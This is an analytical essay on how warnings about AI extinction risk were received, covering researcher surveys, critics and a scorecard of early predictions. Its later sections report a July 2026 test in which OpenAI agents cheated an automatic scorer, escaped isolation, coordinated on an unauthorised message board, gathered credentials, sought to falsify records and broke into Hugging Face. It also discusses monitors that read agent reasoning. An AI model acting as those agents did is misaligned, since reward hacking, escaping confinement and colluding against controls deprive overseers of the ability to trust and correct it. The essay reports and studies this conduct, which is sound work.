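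Newspapers still invoked the same films as in 2001. In May 2015 the *New York Times* covered a robotics contest in "Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away" (Markoff, 2015), which introduced the fears of Musk, Hawking and Gates through the robots in *Ex Machina* and *Chappie*. The contest between clumsy robots was some evidence of how far robotics had come, but the warnings had never depended on machines that could walk.

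### Cegłowski's two kinds of argument

In October 2016, Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a witty talk attacking the warnings, called "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". He first set out Bostrom's premises fairly, then gave reasons to doubt them. One was that Hawking, for all his intelligence, couldn't have got an unwilling cat into a carrier. The example rightly shows that thinking doesn't move objects by itself, but people regularly take unwilling cats to the vet because, as a group, they have found ways to manage them.

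Cegłowski then argued against the idea by pointing to the people who believe it. If people in robes and beads come to the door with an argument that nobody can refute, he said, their manner is still good evidence that they belong to a cult. He mocked the grandiosity of people who expect to save the universe, and asked what believing the idea does to a person. Unlike the anonymous researcher in *Wired*, he said openly that this was a separate kind of argument, and he made it after addressing the idea itself.

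*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) collects dozens of such remarks from published sources, including "luddite", "crypto-religious", "Terminator-like fantasies" and "nerd Apocalypse". It also includes "paranoid", from a reader's comment on an article by the psychologist Steven Pinker, so someone did eventually use the word in writing, though apparently no one prominent did.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist worried about superintelligent AI, also disqualified opponents. He called the more extreme ones "deniers", compared them with people who deny climate change, and judged them against the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community". That community mostly attracts people who already share the worry. Climate scientists also have a century of temperature records, and Yampolskiy granted that the evidence about future superintelligence wasn't as strong as the evidence for climate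 change.

### Hinton changes his mind

Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, and in the 2010s he played down the danger. In May 2023 he left Google to talk about it freely. He said he had expected machines smarter than people to be thirty to fifty years away or more, and no longer thought so. The new language models had impressed him, and he had come to believe that digital minds have an advantage over brains. Thousands of copies of one program can each learn something different and then share it almost at once, while people teach one another slowly through language.

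Later that month Hinton signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton, also signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers wrote that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that they had kept the statement short to overcome this.

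The statement contains no argument, probability or policy, so it couldn't persuade anyone who wanted reasons. But after it, critics could no longer reply that real experts weren't worried. Hinton had no better proof of the danger in 2023 than Good had in 1965, but he knew far more about the machines, and his change of mind made his life's work seem less valuable.

### What surveys of researchers found

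A survey can reach some people who would never sign a public statement. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, ran an early one because some people ignored the subject or took it for science fiction. Of the 549 people they invited in 2012 and 2013, 170 answered. The median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050. On average, respondents put the chance of an "existential catastrophe" in the long run at 18 percent. But many of them had attended conferences on the future of AI. The 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors gave an average of 8 percent.

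AI Impacts, a research group in California, has since run four larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading venues. The third column of the table gives the year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, based on the combined answers. The last column gives the median probability that respondents assigned to an outcome such as human extinction.

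| Survey taken | Researchers | Even chance by | Median risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The 2016 and 2023 questions described the bad outcome differently. The 2016 question was about an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with extinction as the example. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the main question from 2023, which 1,321 people answered. They estimated the probability of AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which would include people surviving as powerless dependants of machines. The mean was 16.2 percent, far above the median of 5 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers.

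AI Impacts took the fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10 percent. After removing people invited by mistake, the group analysed 1,580 replies. The mean answer to the extinction question was 18.3 percent.

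The median had doubled in a year, from 5 to 10 percent, but probably not because of sudden alarm. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 once more than half of them answer 10 or higher. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the survey asked. In 2024, 51 percent did, across three versions of the question.

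Nine in ten researchers did not answer, and the worried ones may have been more likely to reply. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered this possibility in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, supposing that concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond. If that were true of the 2024 result, the share of researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more would fall from 51 percent to about 26 percent, still a quarter of the field. (Out of 100 researchers, the 26 concerned ones would count three times, as 78, against the other 74, making up 51 percent of the replies.)

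People already interested in the subject can give much higher numbers. At a public event on it at Harvard, the median answer beforehand was between 40 and 60 percent. On the other hand, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent optimists. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts probably reached too few people at the leading companies, which now publish less.

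Critics also object to asking researchers about extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the complaint that the question promotes the idea, and that preoccupation with extinction draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Researchers do seem to worry more about nearer problems. In 2024, 83 percent saw AI-made misinformation as a reason for substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study, more than 4,000 AI researchers could name their own main worry, and only 3 percent named existential risk. A researcher can still think there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe some day while worrying mostly about nearer problems.

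Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* concludes more harshly that the field "can't agree on anything", because a quarter of the 2024 respondents said 1 percent or less and a quarter said 25 percent or more. He is right that nobody should treat 10 percent as a measurement. But about three-quarters of those who answered were at or above Bostrom's 1 percent threshold for paying attention, so the disagreement is mostly about how much attention to pay. A November 2026 poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts found the same kind of split. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk before 2050 at 60 to 80 percent, while others found the evidence very weak or refused to guess.

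### September 2026

According to a Bloomberg article summarised in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the people journalists now called "doomers" seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026. Investors and reporters were more interested in how AI would affect the economy. Then in July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company during a test.

In early September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that this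 was his personal view, not the company's, and that he thought the risk from existing models was low. Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

When the BBC asked Hinton about the 10 percent, he said it didn't seem an unreasonable estimate but added, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The second remark deserves as much weight as the first. When several eminent people name the same figure in the same week, they may all be repeating one guess.

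On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate new models. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this was too little, since a company that believed in the danger could stop. He spoke in a series of interviews about the risk with twelve current and former employees of the big laboratories, described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Irving put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Palisade Research, the non-profit that organised the interviews, admitted that it had found people through its own contacts and that safety staff were over-represented.

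The head of a leading AI company was now asking the industry to slow down, which Yudkowsky had refused to do twenty-five years earlier unless someone explained in detail why it would reduce the risk. Researchers in general were less united. In the 2024 survey, 34 percent were most optimistic about a slower pace of development over the next five years, and another 34 percent about a faster one. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

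### What changed people's minds?

Better arguments can't fully explain why the warnings gained a hearing. In 2009, a year after Omohundro's paper on AI drives and Yudkowsky's chapter on global risk, the AAAI panel reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and remained sceptical. Most of what Bostrom argued in 2014 was already in print. His book made the case easier to find and cite, and Russell cited both Bostrom and Omohundro when he explained his own concern.

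Fame alone didn't get the warnings a hearing either. Hawking was as famous in 2001 as in 2014, but people answered his 2001 warning with jokes about Arnold Schwarzenegger. Sceptics could reply that no real expert agreed until someone like Russell, and then Hinton, backed the warnings.

Money helped the subject grow. Musk gave $10 million for safety research in January 2015, and other donors followed, which funded jobs and many papers. People paid to study a danger have a financial reason to believe in it. But far more money went into building AI than into studying its risks, so if financial interest determined researchers' views, most of them should have become less worried.

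Visible progress in AI best explains when the warnings gained a hearing. Selman said his colleagues changed their minds mainly because machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)". Hinton changed his mind after using the new language models. In the surveys, the date by which machines were expected to outdo people at everything moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022, then by twelve years between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT's release.

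The median estimate of the danger was 5 percent in both 2016 and 2023. Progress in AI was evidence about how soon powerful machines would arrive, and researchers came to think they were nearer. It seems to have done much less to change their view of how such machines would treat us. The 2016 estimate also implies that quite a few researchers already gave the risk a real probability when hardly any of them said so in public. Russell had reported that senior people who had never shown concern were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". Much of the change after 2023 may therefore have been in what people were willing to say.

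### "Doomers"

The mockery continued into 2025. In February the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Kilty had made the same complaint about Joy in 2000. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened politicians into passing rules that would hurt its smaller competitors. In November Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told a worried senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him.

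Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argued that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than design them, and so can't be sure what goals the systems will end up with. Adam Becker's review in *The Atlantic* was headlined "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". In the *New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared reading the book to being stuck in a room with annoying students on their first try at mushrooms. *New Scientist* said AI wasn't going to kill us all, "despite what this new book says". The title invited some of this reaction because it leaves no room for doubt, while most researchers who share the worry put the chance of disaster well below half.

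The comparison with Hollywood films also persisted. In 2026 The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* described a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, in which 64 percent feared that AI would cost jobs and 27 percent feared that a rogue AI would destroy civilisation. The writer called the latter "the Hollywood scenario" and said that parts of the AI industry "love to debate" it.

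Criticism of the people giving the warnings has changed most. In 2001 critics dismissed them as amateurs with no running code, but by 2025 many of them had written the code, and critics called them insiders with a commercial interest. Some suspicion is fair, and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers of the Palisade interviews to be wary of her because the laboratory pays her. But commercial interest can't explain why Yudkowsky said much the same before any of these companies existed, or why Hinton and Coxon left theirs.

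Careful sceptics are still examining the gap in Good's 1965 argument. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) accepts that some programs can now propose and test changes to their own code, including changes that make them better at making further changes. But it points out that this doesn't yet demonstrate "a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence".

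## Which early claims have events supported?

People have argued since 1965 about whether machines could keep accelerating their own improvement, and by late 2026 they had some relevant measurements. Events have also tested many of both sides' more modest early claims. Claims about machines far more capable than people remain untested because nobody has built such a machine.

| Early claim | Made by | Result by late 2026 |
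|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence before 2001, or by 2010 | Good, Yudkowsky | Contradicted |
| A small team will write a self-improving AI by hand | Yudkowsky | Contradicted so far |
| Machines will pursue goals their makers didn't intend | Bostrom, Yudkowsky | Supported |
| Machines will speed up AI research | Good | Supported |
| The speed-up will feed itself and become an explosion | Good | Untested |
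| A superintelligence with the wrong goal will kill everyone | Bostrom, Yudkowsky | Untested |
| Friendliness will be relatively easy once a machine is intelligent | Halevy | Contradicted where reliability matters |
| Society won't invest billions in machines that exceed us | Reddy | Contradicted |
| Software improves more slowly than hardware | Holland | True in 2000, contradicted since |
| Wealthy organisations will own the strongest systems | Hibbard | Supported |
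| Progress will be gradual and spread over many firms | Hanson | Supported so far |

### How the machines arrived

The predicted dates are the clearest failures. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century, and Yudkowsky's plan set 2010 as its target. A missed target isn't quite a false forecast, but Yudkowsky had also named 2021 in the article he later marked obsolete, and that year passed too. Vinge's range runs until 2030 and Moravec expected human-level machines by 2040, so neither has failed yet. Still, people who discounted the nearest dates in 2000 were right.

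Yudkowsky was also wrong to expect that programmers would write a seed AI and understand how it worked. The strongest systems of 2026 are neural networks that large companies train on enormous amounts of data, and no programmer writes down the systems' goals. Nobody has proved that a small team could never succeed by writing a seed AI, but the Institute never produced one. He was closer on a modest part of the plan, which was to start with a tool that helped programmers find bugs. AI has entered AI research largely by helping people program.

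He was wrong about the method, and if anything, the actual method makes the problem he worried about harder. The Institute wanted to design an AI that would treat its own goals as open to correction, but an engineer can't simply write that design into a network whose goals emerge from training.

Holland's doubts about software now look mistaken, though he described the past accurately when he spoke. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better methods cut the time needed to train a language model to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Doubling every eighteen months would have given only about a 25-fold improvement over those seven years. Training time is one narrow measure, and some of the new methods may work well only on very large computers. The program that won at Go in 2016 also owed its success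 to a better method. Holland's doubt that machines would think even by 2100 remains untested.

John Koza told the same Stanford audience that matching a human mind would take much more computing power, according to the attendee's summary on Slashdot. He was thinking of programs that evolve, which is not how engineers build the leading systems, but he was right about the need for more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Even fourfold annual growth multiplies the amount by about 270 million over fourteen years.

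That appetite favoured the rich, as Hibbard had predicted. His 2003 critique said that the most powerful AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. His figure looked small by 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by *The Economist* which found that the American data-centre projects developers had cancelled over three years were alone worth $85 billion, seventeen times his figure.

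Raj Reddy expected society to refuse to spend billions on machines that exceed people, and he was wrong about the spending. But local opposition stopped at least 20 of these projects in the first three months of 2026. This gives some support to Brown and Duguid, who thought neighbours and governments would slow new technologies as they had slowed nuclear power.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

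The best evidence about unintended goals comes from an OpenAI test of how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a task without step-by-step instructions. It meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet, but some got around these controls and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

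OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the third from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

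Many agents had received an impossible task by mistake and looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but believed the scorer would check how they had got it. It didn't, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

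OpenAI had said earlier that the models acted without malice and "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", as Fortune (2026) reported. This resembles the "indifference, not malice" of the Institute's 2010 paper. The agents also pursued a narrow goal far past the point anyone wanted, as Bostrom's machine does on a much larger scale when it turns the solar system into a calculator. Holland had remarked that builders often don't know what to reward. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved, it found that elaborate cheating had become more common and that the training had reinforced it.

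Omohundro's theory of drives fits some of the behaviour. He expected machines with many different goals to seek the same resources. Similarly, several agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group.

Other behaviour fits the early theory less well. The Institute's car-painting AI guards its goal against any change, but OpenAI lists agents "adopting goals from one another" among the causes of the incident. One agent hesitated to act without permission, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off, while some of these agents deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the rest. An agent working for a shared project might sensibly accept that loss, so this doesn't refute Omohundro's argument. But these agents look more like people, whose drives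 compete, than like a mind with a single top goal.

The incident partly supports Vinge's doubts about confinement. Although OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand, the agents got out without needing to persuade anyone. OpenAI regained control by stopping the runs and locking the main model away, but nobody knows whether people could do the same with a much more capable system.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report. They stated that, apart from the removals they marked, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI's own account is a company's explanation of its own failure, though much of what it admits is embarrassing.

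### Was friendliness easy after all?

Part of Halevy's claim looks right. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its model broke into infrastructure during the same kind of test. Adding the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. With these additions, programmers had made an already highly capable machine friendlier, roughly as Halevy said they would.

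A low rate of dangerous actions isn't enough for safety when machines act on a huge scale. Anthropic ran about 30,000 agents at a time on one internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so the monitor must have blocked over 21,000. Some of these were probably harmless, and the monitor may also have missed some dangerous actions.

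Anthropic put about 6 percent of its AI research computing into safety work in a sample week that July. The figure reflects one company's choice, so it doesn't establish that friendliness takes little work, as Halevy might argue. OpenAI had strong reasons to make its models reliable, yet in August 2026 it was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind while it tested its safeguards. Halevy was wrong if "relatively easy" meant that developers would solve the problem by the time it mattered, but he may still be right that making a machine safe takes less work than making it intelligent.

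The Institute's own reassurance failed too. It had argued, in a passage Hibbard quoted in 2003, that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were "most likely to be able to handle the problems of Friendly AI". OpenAI has bright researchers, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, one team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what it meant.

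Hibbard expected the owners to choose their machines' goals, and Yudkowsky answered that the real danger was somebody destroying the world by accident. The July incident supports Yudkowsky's view on that point. A wealthy organisation owned the system, as Hibbard predicted, but the system's agents pursued something the owner had never wanted.

### Knowing what people want

Language models are good at judging what people would want, which is a difficulty for the early argument that nobody had to face in 2001. Almost any recent model can explain why covering the galaxy with smiley faces wouldn't make anyone happy.

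In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued on Less Wrong that people should be less worried because GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. As he read them, Yudkowsky and his colleagues had thought it extremely hard to get human values into a form a machine could use. Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a clever machine to understand human wishes, and that the hard part was getting it to act on them.

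Each side can find support in what Yudkowsky and the Institute published in 2001. Yudkowsky wrote that if an AI could fully grasp why the story of the solar-system calculator is alarming, the problem might go away. Barnett thought that hope had come true. But in the Institute's car-painting example, the AI understood that the factory wanted red cars and resisted anyway. By 2006, in his argument with Hibbard about smiles, Yudkowsky was separating the ability to understand what people want from the ability to act on it. So Barnett was right about part of the early case, but the stronger part never depended on machines misunderstanding people.

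The July incident suggests the distinction matters in practice. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's cheating and were generally inclined to help their "peers". One agent noted that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another looked at the message board, called the activity "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. Knowing that people would object was evidently not enough to stop most of the agents, although it may have stopped the others.

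A machine's grasp of human wishes can also help people keep control of it. OpenAI has AI systems that read its agents' written reasoning and look for misconduct. It hadn't run them on this test, but it later found that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Such a monitor has to recognize what people would object to, and the early writers gave little thought to using one machine's understanding of people to police another machine. The monitor's value depends on the agents continuing to reason openly. Many of them looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, but they didn't seem to disguise their reasoning. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than the people at OpenAI.

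### Does the speed-up feed itself?

I. J. Good expected machines to help design better machines, and they now do. Anthropic tracks this with a scale from 0, where people do everything, to 5, where AI works with no human involved. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, Anthropic's model Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. Claude had not reached level 5 in any area. Anthropic calculated these figures from its internal records, so outsiders can't easily check them.

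If research tasks follow one another and the 26 percent that Claude leads took no time at all, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), because the other 74 percent would take as long as before. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller if everyone has to wait for experiments to finish. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress very much.

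For an explosion, each improvement also has to bring about the next one at full strength. Cunningham and colleagues express this as three numbers multiplied together:

- how much methods improve in response to growth in research effort
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when methods improve

If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even without more staff or computers. The product therefore plays much the same role as r in the simple model of Good's argument.

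They put the first number at about 1 and the third at 6.5, measuring capability in points on an index that combines many tests. For the product to exceed 1, the second number must be more than 1/6.5, which means each extra point must make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and engineers at Anthropic have reported a fourfold productivity gain from using its models. That is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. The product is therefore about 0.6, and reaching 1 would have required a more than ninefold gain.

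Even 9 percent is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would give only about 4 percent a point. But Cunningham and colleagues believe the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They call the calculation very rough, and several of its inputs are little better than guesses.

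The feedback Good described exists, but it doesn't yet appear strong enough to produce his explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that "positive feedback does not imply runaway growth", since shortages of computing, energy or data may hold the process back. Observing how fast AI improves isn't enough to settle the question. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a system can cross the threshold before the acceleration becomes visible, and it can also progress rapidly without crossing it.

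### Sudden or gradual?

Hanson has so far been more accurate about how progress would spread. Several companies have built powerful systems, and none has left the others far behind. Capabilities have grown over many releases, which gave the public and governments time to notice.

Hanson did less well on the details. He thought copies of scanned human brains were the most likely route to machines that could do people's work, and nobody has made one. The enormous jump in economic growth he forecast hasn't come either. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. But Hanson didn't say the jump would come by 2026, so this part of his forecast is untested.

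Yudkowsky's prediction of a sudden takeoff is also untested. He expected it to begin with a machine that could improve itself without help, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says of that stage, "We are not there yet". Years of gradual progress before that point are compatible with his view, although he had expected a much quicker route from an unimpressive program to superintelligence.

Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views may also be less opposed than they seemed in 2008. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when organisations share improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation is. That would combine Hanson's picture of many firms trading with one another with an acceleration like the one Yudkowsky feared.

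The gradual future Hanson expected was supposed to give people a chance to correct their mistakes. OpenAI had that chance between May and July 2026, when warning signs appeared weeks before the breach, but largely missed it.

### Crying wolf

In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, said people who warn about AI had a "crying wolf problem" because companies kept releasing new systems, the world did not end, and listeners were beginning to discount the warnings.

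The charge fits some early statements. Someone who thought in 2001 that tomorrow might be "the Final Dawn" was raising an alarm about machines that posed no such danger. But wrongly dating the arrival of superintelligence is different from wrongly dating a disaster, and well-known examples of the second are hard to find. In 2023 Hinton expected machines smarter than people within five to twenty years, so his forecast can't be judged wrong until 2043.

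Asking for precautions against a possible danger isn't the same as predicting that it will happen, though critics also count proposals for regulation as predictions. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy non-profit, recommended strict requirements for models whose training took as few as 10^23 operations, although companies had already released models above that level. The threshold looks too low in hindsight, and setting it there probably hurt the group's credibility somewhat. Warnings that give no dates can't be proven wrong, so the passing years do little to support them either.

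The attack by AI agents in July made it harder to maintain that there was no danger at all, whatever one thinks about extinction. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". So did one of the outside investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, adding that it might be the last one people get. In September President Trump still dismissed fears about the technology's risks as "a hoax", according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

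The lack of a catastrophe so far is reassuring only to the extent that the warnings predicted one by now. Suppose a listener initially gave a warning a 50 percent chance of being right, and the sceptics' view implied no chance of catastrophe by 2026. If the warning implied a 90 percent chance by then, the listener should now give it only about a 9 percent chance of being right. If it implied a 2 percent chance, because the dangerous machines were still to come, the listener should lower the estimate only to about 49.5 percent. Most of the serious warnings were of this second kind. If a forecast of extinction did come true, nobody would be left to record it.
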